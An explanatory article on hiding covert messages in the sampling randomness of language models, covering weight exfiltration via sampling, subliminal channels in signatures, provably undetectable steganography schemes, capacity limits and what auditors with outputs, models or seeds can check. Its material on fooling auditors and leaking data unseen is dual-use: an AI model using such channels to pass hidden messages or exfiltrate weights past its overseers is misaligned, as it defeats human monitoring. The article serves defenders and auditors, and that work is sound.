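# Covert Signals in the Sampling Randomness of AI Models: What Can Be Hidden and What Auditors Can Detect

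## How language models use random numbers, and who controls them

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and separate software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This random selection, called sampling, is the main reason a chatbot usually gives different answers when asked the same question twice. A long response contains hundreds or thousands of these random choices, and most of them could have gone another way without a reader finding the text odd.

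Whoever controls the random numbers could, in principle, use them to hide a message in the model's choice of words. A confederate who knew what to look for could recover the message, while everyone else would see an ordinary answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an intruder who uses this method to steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The provider of a popular model has to let text leave its data centre all day, often hundreds of gigabytes of it, so it cannot prevent the theft by blocking all outgoing text. A customer might instead worry that the provider's software is passing on confidential data.

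A single word choice can't reveal a covert signal, because ordinary random sampling could have produced the same word. If the model gives "glad" a probability of 30% and "happy" 25%, a reader who sees "happy" can't tell whether it was picked at random or to carry a signal. Even serious sampling faults can go unnoticed for a while. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at the AI company Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being picked. The bug put Thai and Chinese characters into answers to English questions, yet went undetected for weeks. A deliberate sender would avoid such obvious errors, which would make the signal harder to notice.

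### From scores to a token

The model's direct output at each step is a list of scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has logit z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Take a vocabulary of just four tokens, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the same logits give about 0.73, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05. At temperature 2 they give about 0.37, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.18. Many systems also drop unlikely tokens before the draw: top-k filtering keeps only the k most probable, and top-p filtering keeps the smallest group of top tokens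 whose probabilities add up to at least p.

The random numbers for the draw come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. In the setup Rinberg and colleagues describe, the generator takes the seed and a token's position in the response and returns a number for that position. If the generator is good and the seed is secret, an outsider cannot predict the next number or distinguish the sequence from a truly random one.

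Serving software commonly turns a random number into a token in one of two ways. The first, the inverse probability transform, lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. In the example, A covers 0 to 0.5, B covers 0.5 to 0.75, C covers 0.75 to 0.875 and D covers the rest. The software draws one number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains it, so a draw of 0.6 picks B. According to Rinberg and colleagues, the Hugging Face library and Ollama, two popular tools for running models, use this method.

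The other method, the Gumbel-max trick, draws a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The software adds each number to the logarithm of that token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. The natural logarithms for A to D are about −0.69, −1.39, −2.08 and −2.08. If the random numbers are 0.1, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.4, the totals are −0.59, −0.19, −1.78 and −2.48, so the software picks B. The random numbers must follow the Gumbel distribution for each token's chance of being picked to equal its probability. Karvonen and colleagues report that most modern serving programs, including the open-source vLLM, use this method because it runs efficiently on graphics processors.

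A reader of the finished text could not tell which method produced it, since both methods give the same distribution. But they do not give the same token for the same seed, so anyone checking a draw has to know which one the software used. Rinberg and colleagues also point out that when top-p filtering leaves only one candidate, Ollama skips the draw and its generator does not advance, so its state no longer matches that of a checker that draws every time. Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. The original versions preserve the large model's probabilities, but some variants accept any draft token that is likely enough, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that this can leave more room for hidden data.

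At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so programs treat this setting as a special case. vLLM switches to greedy sampling, which always picks the token with the highest score. This uses no random numbers, so whoever controls the generator cannot affect the choice. Anyone with a copy of the model can then work out what the next token should be, unless the top scores are so close that tiny numerical differences between computers could change which is highest.

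### How much one choice can carry

Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a choice is. An outcome with probability p contributes log2(1/p) bits of surprise, and entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes. In the example, A brings 1 bit, B brings 2, and C and D bring 3 each, so the entropy is

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

This is also the most that the choice could carry on average, provided the sender leaves the probabilities unchanged. Rinberg and colleagues derive this limit from Claude Shannon's 1948 proof that no code can store the output of a random source in fewer bits, on average, than the source's entropy. Suppose a scheme reliably hid two random bits in each choice of our four tokens. One could then store the two bits by storing the token, which takes 1.75 bits on average with a suitable code. This would contradict Shannon's theorem, because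 two random bits have an entropy of two bits.

A sender could send the full two bits by using all four tokens equally often. But C and D would then each appear a quarter of the time, although the model gives each a probability of one eighth, and an auditor who knows the model's probabilities would notice after enough responses. The cap therefore applies to a sender who wants to avoid statistical detection, which is the case considered here.

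The cap depends on temperature and context. A choice among the four tokens can carry nothing at temperature zero, at most about 1.19 bits at temperature 0.5, and at most about 1.94 bits at temperature 2. Context matters because some tokens are almost fully predictable, such as the end of a common phrase or a closing bracket in code, while others have many plausible alternatives. For example, a 500-token response with an average entropy of one bit per token could hold at most 500 bits, or about 62 bytes. That is enough for a 256-bit encryption key but far too little for a large model's weights. Rinberg and colleagues note that published schemes for hiding data in model text come close to the cap when nobody alters the text in transit.

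### Who controls the draw, and who can check it

The model's weights determine the probability of each possible next token. In the standard arrangement, the serving software then draws a token at random, and the weights play no part in that draw. The weights can still make some tokens more likely than others, but whether this is enough to make the model itself a sender of covert signals is a harder question than whether people or servers can be senders.

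The deployer, the organisation that runs the model and the software, normally chooses everything else: the generator, the sampling method, the settings and the seed. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility* page, the program's global seed is 0 unless the deployer changes it. The deployer cannot leave it unset, because several processes working on the same response have to draw the same tokens. A deployer who keeps the default therefore starts every run from a publicly known number. Even with a fixed seed, vLLM guarantees repeatable results only on the same hardware and program version, and only with extra settings switched on.

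Customers of the large commercial providers seem to be losing what control they had over sampling. In November 2023 OpenAI let users supply a seed and promised a "best effort" at repeating the same answer. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user describes the setting as deprecated in one programming interface and missing from another. In a second thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error message showing that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, customers who use Anthropic's model through Amazon's cloud must also use a temperature of 1.0. The forum posts are weak evidence of company policy, but customers who cannot set the temperature to zero lose the simplest check on a provider. For openly available models, Karvonen and colleagues recommend this check,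 which is to send the provider some questions at temperature zero and compare the answers with those of a trusted copy.

An intruder who takes over the server gains the deployer's control of the random draw. Rinberg and colleagues assume a worst case in which the intruder can rewrite every outgoing message and has an outside partner, the receiver, who collects the responses and extracts the data. The receiver can choose the questions, the sampling settings and the seeds, and would need only an ordinary customer account to do so.

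The auditor is whoever tries to detect hidden messages, and who that is depends on who is under suspicion. For Rinberg and colleagues it is the deployer's own security team, checking servers that someone may have broken into. Karvonen and colleagues consider a customer checking a provider. The customer's position is weaker, since the possible sender also keeps the records. What an auditor can establish depends mostly on access:

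| What the auditor has | What the auditor can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether many responses, taken together, look as they should | Any individual choice |
| The model as well | The probability of each token | Why one likely token appeared and not another |
| The sampling code as well | How the program should draw | Whether that program ran, and with what seed |
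| The recorded seeds as well | Which token the draw should have produced | Where the seed came from |

A checker gains the most from having the seeds, because without them many different responses fit the model's probabilities equally well. Karvonen and colleagues found that with a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and checker, and there were typically only two or three candidates for the rest. Inspecting the model's internal computation is a poor substitute for having the seeds. In some verification methods, the provider sends compact fingerprints of the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to the logits. These fingerprints show that the provider ran the right model over the text, but not that it sampled the text honestly, because text from any other source would pass the same check.

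Seeds help only if the sender did not pick them. Rinberg and colleagues require the random numbers in their scheme to come from a trusted generator that the adversary can neither choose nor bias. Otherwise, they write, "the sampler itself becomes a covert channel".

### The bill that leaks

The term "covert channel" goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, by the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973). Lampson imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that belongs to someone else, and wants to be sure that the service passes none of the data to its owner. He called this the confinement problem. He observed that a service that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong results, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

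Even if files and messages between the service and its owner are blocked, the service can leak data by encoding it in the amount of the bill, because the owner must at least receive a copy. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits" and that getting it to zero would take more far-reaching measures. His remedy, which he called masking, was to let the customer determine the bill from the vendor's published prices, with the vendor free to refuse the job. The service then can't hide data in the amount because it doesn't set it.

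A sampled response closely resembles the bill. It must be sent, it has a legitimate purpose, and it contains a quantity that someone had to choose and that no reader can verify at a glance. The counterpart to masking is to have a party other than the suspected sender supply the random numbers, and to check that the software used them. Lampson also offered a less demanding option for customers who could tolerate some leakage, which was to limit how much a channel could carry. Rinberg and colleagues take this second approach. They try to force an intruder to choose between getting caught and leaking very slowly, rather than to stop every leak.

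Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, changes Lampson's story so that the customer cannot recompute the bill and can judge only whether the amount is roughly plausible. The most she can do is bound the leak by the capacity of each bill times the number of bills. An auditor who has the model but not the seeds is in much the same position. Schroeder de Witt adds that a limit on the number of bits leaked does not limit the harm when the sender and receiver are capable agents who can both recognise the most damaging fact, which may take only one bit to convey, such as whether a person has a certain diagnosis.

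Lampson used the term more narrowly than people do today. He classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel and kept "covert" for paths not meant to carry information at all, such as the load a program puts on a shared machine. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, describes how security researchers later came to count leaks through shared storage and through timing as covert channels, and to call leaks through permitted messages information hiding. In the broad sense, which is the useful one for sampling, a covert channel is any path that carries information although nobody meant it for communication. The random picks inside a response qualify even though the response itself is meant to be read.

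Steganography means hiding a message in ordinary-looking content, such as the last digits of a photograph's colour values, so that others don't notice there is a message. A covert channel is the path the hidden message takes, so a sender who hides data in a model's random picks is doing steganography over a covert channel. A watermark may rely on the same randomness, but its purpose is to show a key holder where a text came from, and in the simplest case checking for it gives only a yes or no. Deployers may announce a watermark. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) announced one in November for text from several Claude models.

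Timing side channels carry information in when something happens, such as the pauses between tokens, rather than in the text. They would work just as well at temperature zero, with every token correct. Rinberg and colleagues exclude these channels by assumption, so their limits on leakage apply to the tokens but not to their timing.

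## Subliminal channels in digital signatures

The random number used in a digital signature is closely analogous to a sampled token, and cryptographers have studied it since the late 1970s. A digital signature is a string of digits attached to a message to prove who sent it. The signer computes it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In many schemes, the signer also picks a new random number for each signature. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at the US weapons laboratory Sandia, discovered that the choice of this number could carry a hidden message.

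Simmons presented his discovery in 1983 as the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in separate cells can communicate only through messages carried by the warden's agents. The warden allows this because he hopes to fool one of them with a forged message, but he insists on reading everything. The prisoners expect forgeries, so they insist on authenticating their messages. The warden agrees because he can still read the text and check that it is harmless. The prisoners then hide their escape plans in the authentication. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains that he called this a subliminal channel because it lies in the open but the warden cannot detect it.

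### Counting missiles without locating them

*On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) calls the prisoners' problem "a ruse" to interest academics in arms control treaty verification, some of which was still classified. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering a protocol in 1978 that would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them.

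*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes the plan. Trucks would move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy every silo. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report one bit, indicating whether a missile was there, and sign the report so that the Americans could not fake it. An American facility would pass the reports on to Moscow. Ten more bits in a report could identify the silo, because ten bits have 1,024 possible values. In terms of the prisoners' problem, the sensor and Moscow were the prisoners and the United States was the warden.

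According to a ScienceBlogs post (2018), Simmons saw the protocol because Sandia was helping to design the hardware, and experts had already approved it by then. The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, thought his attack would work in theory but would be easy to prevent. The government dropped the plan, which Simmons attributed to its cost and not to the flaw. Some of the history is uncertain. Simmons wrote his account about 20 years later, partly from notes he no longer understood. A reader of the blog also doubted the background story, arguing that the SALT 2 arms treaty did not require any cut in Minuteman missiles. Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the MX, another US missile of the time, but this would not affect the cryptography.

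### Many valid signatures for one message

Simmons's simplest example is a code in which every message has two valid encrypted forms. The warden can decrypt either form and finds the same innocent text. The sender uses one form to send a 0 and the other to send a 1, so the decrypted text contains no trace of the hidden bit.

Randomised signatures offer far more than two forms. In the ElGamal scheme, which Simmons analysed, the public values are a prime p, a base g and the signer's public key y = g^x mod p. Here x is the secret key, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. To sign a message M, the signer picks a random number k, computes r = g^k mod p, and finds the number s for which

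M = x·r + k·s (mod p − 1).

The signature is the pair (r, s). Anyone can check it by confirming that y^r · r^s and g^M leave the same remainder mod p. For example, with p = 11, g = 2, x = 3, y = 8 and the message M = 5, the signer gets (2, 9), (8, 7), (7, 2) or (6, 3), depending on k. These numbers are far too small for real use. All four signatures pass the check, because y^r · r^s leaves a remainder of 10 each time, the same as 2^5. The warden can confirm that a signature is valid but can't tell from the check why the signer produced that one.

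The equation contains two secrets, x and k, so when p is large, an outsider has no practical way to find either one from the public values. Anyone who shares the signing key x can solve for k, which the warden takes for random noise.

Simmons also calculated how much hidden information a signature can carry. If p is L bits long, a signed message consists of three numbers of about L bits each: the message and the two halves of the signature. There are about 2^(2L) possible signatures, of which about 2^L are valid for a given message. A forger who guesses succeeds about once in 2^L tries, which gives L bits of protection. The signer's choice among the valid signatures can carry another L bits, which honest signers leave unused. The hidden message can therefore be as long as the open one without making forgery any easier for outsiders. Simmons's first construction, from 1983, had no such unused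 capacity, and every hidden bit doubled a forger's chance of success.

Simmons argued that detecting the channel would be as hard as breaking the signature scheme, though proving such a claim requires an exact definition of "undetectable". He also showed that a faster scheme, by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir, had room for the same kind of channel. The mathematician John Pollard broke that scheme within a week of Simmons's talk.

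### What the receiver has to know

A receiver who has the sender's signing key can forge the sender's signature. In the silo plan this would hardly have mattered, since the sensor and Moscow were on the same side. A sender who trusts the receiver less has to accept a smaller channel. *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* (Simmons, 1994) distinguishes the two cases in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), which the US standards agency proposed in 1991. A broadband channel uses all the bits of a signature that do not protect it against forgery, and in the DSA its receiver must hold the signing key. A narrowband channel carries much less, but it gives the receiver no advantage in forging signatures.

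The narrowband channel carries few bits because it takes a lot of computation. In one version, the signer generates signatures until one contains the desired bits, which the receiver can read without a key. Each additional bit doubles the expected work, so ten bits take about a thousand tries. This makes the method slow for long messages, though it is practical for sending something as short as a silo number.

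Simmons suspected that no signature scheme could offer both a large subliminal channel and a safe key. He conjectured that the channel's capacity grows only logarithmically unless the signer trusts the receiver unconditionally, as he describes in *Results concerning the bandwidth of subliminal channels* (1998). *The Newton Channel* (Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, 1996) gives a counterexample in ElGamal, where the signer can reveal part of the key and keep the rest secure. The number of hidden bits per signature equals the number of key bits the signer is willing to compromise. This disproves the conjecture as Simmons stated it, although a larger channel still requires more trust in the receiver, as he thought.

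The same result bears on a dispute about the DSA, which Simmons had called the most hospitable setting yet found for subliminal communication. Some people inferred that its designers had intended this, which a senior National Security Agency official denied. Anderson and colleagues side with the official, and conclude that the DSA minimises covert capacity because its mathematical structure rules out their new channel. "Minimises" seems too strong, since the broadband and narrowband channels that Simmons found remain. They showed only that the DSA offers less room for covert signals than the ElGamal scheme from which it derives.

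### Three conditions for a hidden message

The argument behind all of these channels has three premises:

1. The sender can choose among several outputs that the warden would accept.
2. The warden cannot check where the choice came from.
3. The receiver can tell which choice the sender made.

If all three premises hold, the choice can carry a message that the warden does not see. The premises are not specific to signatures. Simmons similarly notes that a sender may be able to turn redundant information in general, including the extra digits that correct transmission errors, into a covert channel. Each premise is also necessary, as shown by cases in which it fails.

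The sender has no free choice if every message has exactly one valid signature. The basic form of RSA has this property, and *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends it where a hidden bit would be intolerable. Its example is a digital passport, where a government could hide the holder's HIV status or a criminal conviction in the signature. It is not enough for the signer to promise to derive the random number k from the message and the secret key by a fixed rule. An honest signer would then always produce the same signature for a given message, but signatures made with other values of k would still pass the check, and the warden, who lacks the secret key, could not tell whether the signer had followed the rule.

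The warden can check where a signature's random value came from if he supplies part of it. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) presents a protocol based on this idea. The signer chooses a number and sends the warden the message along with a commitment to that number. The commitment works like a sealed envelope, so the warden cannot yet see the number and the signer cannot later change it. The warden replies with a random number of his own. The signer multiplies the two numbers, uses the product as the random value in the signature, and opens the commitment so that the warden can check the multiplication. The warden releases the signature only after this check.

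The signer must commit first, because a signer who saw the warden's number could choose their own to give any desired product. With this order, the product is random whatever the signer chose, because the warden's number is random. The warden also picks the sign of the published numbers, since a number and its negative are equally valid here and the signer could hide a bit in the choice between them.

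Desmedt's authentication protocol prevents the receiver from reading the sender's choice of starting number. The sender proves authorship in a live exchange by answering the receiver's random questions. The sender can start from any number, but the warden multiplies what the sender transmits by a random factor, which scrambles anything encoded in that number. The warden later adjusts the sender's answer to match, so the receiver's check still succeeds. In a fuller version, the warden also mixes random bits into the questions, because the receiver could use them to signal back to the sender.

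Desmedt calls this an active warden because he takes part in the exchange as well as reading it. The prisoners don't have to trust him with the secret key, and he still can't forge their messages, but everyone else has to trust him not to help set up a channel himself. Desmedt suggested the host country for this role in treaty verification and for international banks that some countries barred from encrypting their messages. *Abuses in Cryptography and How to Fight Them* (Desmedt, 1990) extended the problem beyond signatures, starting with a protocol for tossing a coin by telephone.

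Even under these protocols, a sender can convey one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer so that the warden stops the exchange. Desmedt does not count this as subliminal, because the warden sees it happen and can punish the sender. The sender can also hide a little information in the public key, but only once, because the key stays the same after it is published. Digital protocols do not prevent signaling through the timing of messages, which needs a separate remedy. Simmons later asked whether a "subliminal-free" channel is a contradiction in terms, that is, whether anyone can force the subliminal capacity to zero.

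### How far the comparison with tokens goes

Like the random number k, the random draw behind a token selects one of many acceptable outputs. Someone who sees only the output can't tell whether it was chosen at random or by a sender. An auditor who has the model but not the seed can confirm that a token was likely, just as the warden can confirm that a signature is valid.

A warden can check a signature with only the public key, and it either passes or fails, but no such test exists for an answer to a question, because many different texts would be acceptable. Anderson and Petitcolas tell of a censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram and drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" Both wordings gave the same news, but the recipient evidently cared which one the sender had used.

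A warden can reword a model's answer to damage a hidden message without making the answer useless. Ordinary signatures don't allow this, because changing a single digit normally makes one invalid, and Desmedt had to design a special protocol before a warden could alter anything. But the flexibility of text also helps the sender. A signer's ElGamal signature is fixed once the message and the random number k are chosen. Fixing the random draws fixes a model's answer only if the model, the prompt and the settings are fixed too, and an auditor who sees only the text can't confirm any of them. At temperature zero, a model should have one possible answer to a prompt, like a signature scheme with one valid signature per message, but an auditor can't check the answer without running the model.

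An auditor of text has some advantage over the prisoners' warden because tokens are not equally likely. An honest signer picks all permitted values of k equally often, so an encrypted message, which looks like a series of fair coin tosses, can pass for one. But a sender who picks tokens as if they were equally likely leaves a statistical trace, as in the four-token example.

The general idea of Desmedt's remedy, like that of Lampson's masking, also applies to sampling, but compliance is harder to check. Checking that a signer used the warden's number takes a little exact arithmetic. To check a token, the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model to recompute its probabilities, and two computers running the model correctly can still produce slightly different results.

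## What "undetectable" means

A definition of "undetectable" has to specify what the auditor sees, how much computing power the auditor has, and what counts as success. Cryptographers use two standard definitions, both of which compare the suspect output with what the same source would produce if nobody were hiding anything. Christian Cachin's 1998 definition covers all auditors, even those with unlimited computing power. The definition in *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) covers only auditors whose tests finish in a realistic time.

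### Measuring the difference from honest output

Cachin treated detection as a choice between two explanations. Either the source was honest, in which case output x had probability P_c(x), or it was hiding a message, in which case x had probability P_s(x). He measured how far apart the two explanations are by their relative entropy, for which *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) gives the formula

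D(P_c || P_s) = Σ_x P_c(x) · log(P_c(x) / P_s(x))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Perfect security, in Cachin's sense, means a relative entropy of zero.

Take the four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 again, and a careless sender who uses all four equally often to fit two bits into each choice. The relative entropy is

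0.5 × log2(0.5/0.25) + 0.25 × log2(0.25/0.25) + 2 × 0.125 × log2(0.125/0.25) = 0.25 bits.

This is exactly the quarter of a bit by which the sender exceeded the choice's entropy of 1.75 bits. The differences add up over independent choices, so 100 tokens give 25 bits. If an auditor tolerates a fixed rate of false alarms, the chance of missing this sender eventually halves about every four tokens.

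If a sender keeps the relative entropy at zero, any statistical test will raise the alarm equally often on honest output and on the sender's, because both have the same distribution. Collecting more output doesn't help. Wang and Moulin observe in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that the few earlier schemes meeting this condition had a "vanishing rate", meaning that the hidden message became negligible compared with the text carrying it. They proved that a sender can achieve a much higher rate, but their basic result is for symbols drawn independently from one fixed distribution, whereas each word in a text depends on the words before it.

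Some senders are neither perfectly secure nor careless, and deviate only slightly. *L² · M = C² Large Language Models are Covert Channels* (Gaure, Koffas and colleagues, 2024) cites a standard result that the number of samples an auditor needs grows with the inverse square of the deviation. If a sender makes the deviation ten times smaller, the auditor needs about a hundred times as much text. A deviation small enough to go unnoticed in a few emails can therefore be detected in the output of a server that produces billions of tokens.

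### Fair coins and the one-time pad

An old cipher, the one-time pad, shows that perfect security is possible. Suppose a source normally publishes fair coin flips, written as 0s and 1s. The sender and receiver have agreed on a secret string of random bits as long as the message. The sender compares each message bit with the next secret bit and publishes 0 if they match and 1 if they differ.

Whether the message bit is 0 or 1, the published bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because the secret bit is. Any four-bit message, such as 1011, is therefore equally likely to come out as any of the 16 possible four-bit strings. An auditor can count the 1s, look for runs or apply any other statistical test, and will find only what fair coin flips would have produced. The receiver has the secret string and can reverse the comparison to recover the message.

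The sender must not use the secret string twice. If the sender did, anyone could compare the two published strings and see where the messages differ, because the secret bits cancel out, and the differences between two ordinary texts are far from random. The secret string must also be as long as all the messages the sender will ever hide combined, which makes a long correspondence difficult.

People who can't exchange such long strings use a pseudorandom generator with a short secret seed, but this gives up perfect security. With a 256-bit seed, a given 1,000-bit message can produce at most 2^256 different outputs, while 1,000 fair coin flips have 2^1000 possible sequences. An auditor with unlimited computing power who guessed the message could try every seed to see whether one produces the observed output. No real auditor could finish that search, so a useful definition of "undetectable"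 for short seeds has to account for computing time.

### What an efficient auditor can tell

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn define secrecy through a game. The warden first draws as many honest samples as he likes. He then gets access to a second source, which either hides messages or is honest, and has to say which it is. He may choose the messages himself, along with the conversation that comes before them. His advantage is

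| Pr(he answers "hidden" when there are messages) − Pr(he answers "hidden" when there are none) |

A warden who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. The system is secret if no warden can exceed a small advantage ε within a stated number of steps, queries and hidden bits. The general form of the definition covers all efficient wardens, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length k. Each such warden's advantage must be negligible, which means that for every power c, it eventually falls below 1/k^c as k grows.

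The definition is demanding because the warden picks the messages. The output has to look like an honest sender's even to someone who knows exactly what the sender would be hiding. Hopper and colleagues also attach a time to every bit of output, so a sender with flawless text but unusual pauses would fail. Later definitions for language models, such as the one in *Shimmer* (Bai, Pang and colleagues, 2025), compare only the text. A proof under such a definition gives no protection against an auditor who measures timing.

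### When hiding is possible, and how much

The central theorem of Hopper and colleagues is that a sender can hide messages from every efficient warden in any source that is unpredictable enough, provided one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is thought to be an example, because nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product.

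"Unpredictable enough" here refers to minimum entropy, which depends only on the most likely outcome. If that outcome has probability p, the minimum entropy is log2(1/p). The theorem requires more than 1 bit in every block of output, so no possible block may have a probability of one half or more. A single token in the four-token example does not quite meet this requirement. Its average entropy is 1.75 bits, but token A has a probability of exactly one half. A block of two such tokens would qualify, because the most likely pair has a probability of one quarter.

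The theorem also assumes that the sender and receiver share a secret key, and that the sender can draw honest samples at will, including by returning to an earlier point and drawing again. Hopper and colleagues call this sampling "the weakest point of all our constructions". If the honest source is a person writing letters, the sender cannot rewind that person to get an independent second version, and a real warden could exploit this.

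The proof compares the real system with an imaginary one in which truly random values replace those the sender computes from the key. The imaginary system's output has exactly the honest distribution, so the warden's advantage is zero. If a warden does better against the real system, he must be distinguishing the computed values from truly random ones, and one could use him as a test for pseudorandomness. But cryptographers can build, from any one-way function, pseudorandom values that pass every efficient test, so no such efficient warden can exist. Simmons wanted this kind of guarantee for his subliminal channel, because detecting the signal would require solving a problem that people already believe to be hard.

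Conversely, a secret system of this kind can exist only if one-way functions do, because it can also be used for encryption, and earlier work had shown that such encryption requires one-way functions. The one-time pad needs no one-way function, but it doesn't meet the definition, which requires a system to handle messages longer than its key.

The theorem leaves open how much a sender can hide. The cap from Shannon's theorem still applies, and a shared key does not raise it. The receiver has the key before the sender chooses a message, so whatever the receiver learns has to come from the output. In symbols, if M is the message, K the key and X the output, and the receiver can always recover M from X and K, then

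H(M) = H(M | K) ≤ H(X | K) ≤ H(X)

where H stands for entropy and the bar means "for someone who already knows". If the sender has kept the honest distribution, H(X) is simply the entropy of honest output. Rinberg and colleagues start from this limit when they calculate how fast an intruder could leak a model's weights.

### Why language models suit the theory

For almost two decades, the theory lacked a realistic source. *Meteor* (Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues, 2021) describes two obstacles. Nobody can measure the distribution of English exactly, and it keeps changing. Real text also has points where the next word is almost certain, such as "Rex" after "Tyrannosaurus" in a sentence about the largest carnivore of the Cretaceous. Most older schemes needed some minimum entropy at every step and failed at such points.

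A language model removes the first obstacle because anyone with a copy can compute its probabilities. They can also restart the model from an earlier point as often as they like. Perfect sampling, which Hopper and colleagues doubted was possible for people, is routine for a model.

The proofs are also simple because computing the probabilities is separate from drawing a token. Bai and colleagues confine all the randomness to the draw, which applies a fixed rule to random numbers. An auditor who could tell altered text from honest text could therefore also tell altered random numbers from honest ones. If the numbers pass every efficient test, the text does too, so the argument about coin flips extends to whole essays.

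Many earlier attempts to hide messages with neural networks had no such guarantee. According to Bai and colleagues, these methods aimed to produce text that people would find natural, but they altered the model's distribution, and statistical analysis often exposed the result. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes a conflict, identified in 2021, between seeming natural to readers and matching the statistics of ordinary text. A reader's impression is therefore a poor test of whether a text hides anything.

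Meteor was an early practical system with a proof that no efficient auditor, even one with a copy of the model, can distinguish its output from ordinary model output. Kaptchuk and colleagues designed it to help a news site or a friend get messages past a state censor to a dissident. It hides more data at points where more entropy is available.

The proof shows only that the text is indistinguishable from the model's writing, not from a person's. This difference could endanger a dissident, because a censor might ask why a private email reads as if a machine wrote it. It doesn't matter for a company that runs a chatbot, since everyone expects the chatbot's output to come from a model. The proof therefore fits a commercial AI service better than the censorship problem that motivated it.

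In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) moved from security against efficient auditors to perfect security in Cachin's sense. They proved that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it links the hidden message to the text by a coupling. A coupling links two random quantities without changing the probabilities of either. For example, two coins can each be fair and still always land the same way up. The most efficient perfectly secure scheme uses the coupling with the lowest joint entropy, which roughly means the tightest possible link.

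To their knowledge, this gave the first algorithms with perfect security for arbitrary distributions. They tested the approach on the language model GPT-2, an audio model and an image model, and it carried data more efficiently than three earlier methods, including Meteor. But the guarantee holds only if the hidden bits are truly random. If the sender encrypts the message with a short key instead of a one-time pad, an auditor with unlimited computing power could again search through the keys.

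Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly made the schemes more efficient, because recent models leave little entropy to use. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) reports substantially higher capacity than existing methods in tests on three large language models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* reports that the range-coding approach uses close to 100% of the available entropy. Other work has addressed robustness. *STEAD* (2026), for example, combines a proof of indistinguishability with some tolerance for altered text.

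Bai and colleagues say that Meteor wastes the entropy left after each step, which matters most when there is little to begin with. Given the 2026 results, it is prudent for a defender to assume that a sender can use all of the entropy.

Watermarks carry far less because they have to survive editing. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that the best schemes carry about one bit per block of text, and each block needs roughly 128 bits of entropy. Gaure and colleagues measured an average of 1.15 bits of entropy per token in one model, and at that rate a watermark carries one bit in about 110 tokens.

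### The argument and its weak points

These results support an argument that random sampling can conceal messages from any efficient auditor if the model's text contains entropy, the sender preserves the honest distribution, the sender and receiver share a secret, the auditor sees only outputs, and one-way functions exist. The conclusion follows mathematically from these assumptions, so a critic has to show that one of them fails for a particular system.

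**Entropy.** Gaure and colleagues generated 2,200 responses with a small version of Llama 2, an openly available model, and recorded about a million next-token distributions. Around 40% had zero entropy. The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so this happened because the software dropped every token but the most likely one before the draw. The remaining distributions averaged 1.93 bits of entropy. The prompt asked for a humorous story in the style of Shakespeare, which leaves a model more freedom than a factual question would. Bai and colleagues describe the entropy of current popular models as "extremely low".

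A sender can still hide a message when entropy is low, but it takes more tokens. At 1.15 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key would take at least 223 tokens, and a terabyte of model weights would take about seven trillion. The method fails completely only at temperature zero or when filtering leaves just one token, because sampling is then no longer random.

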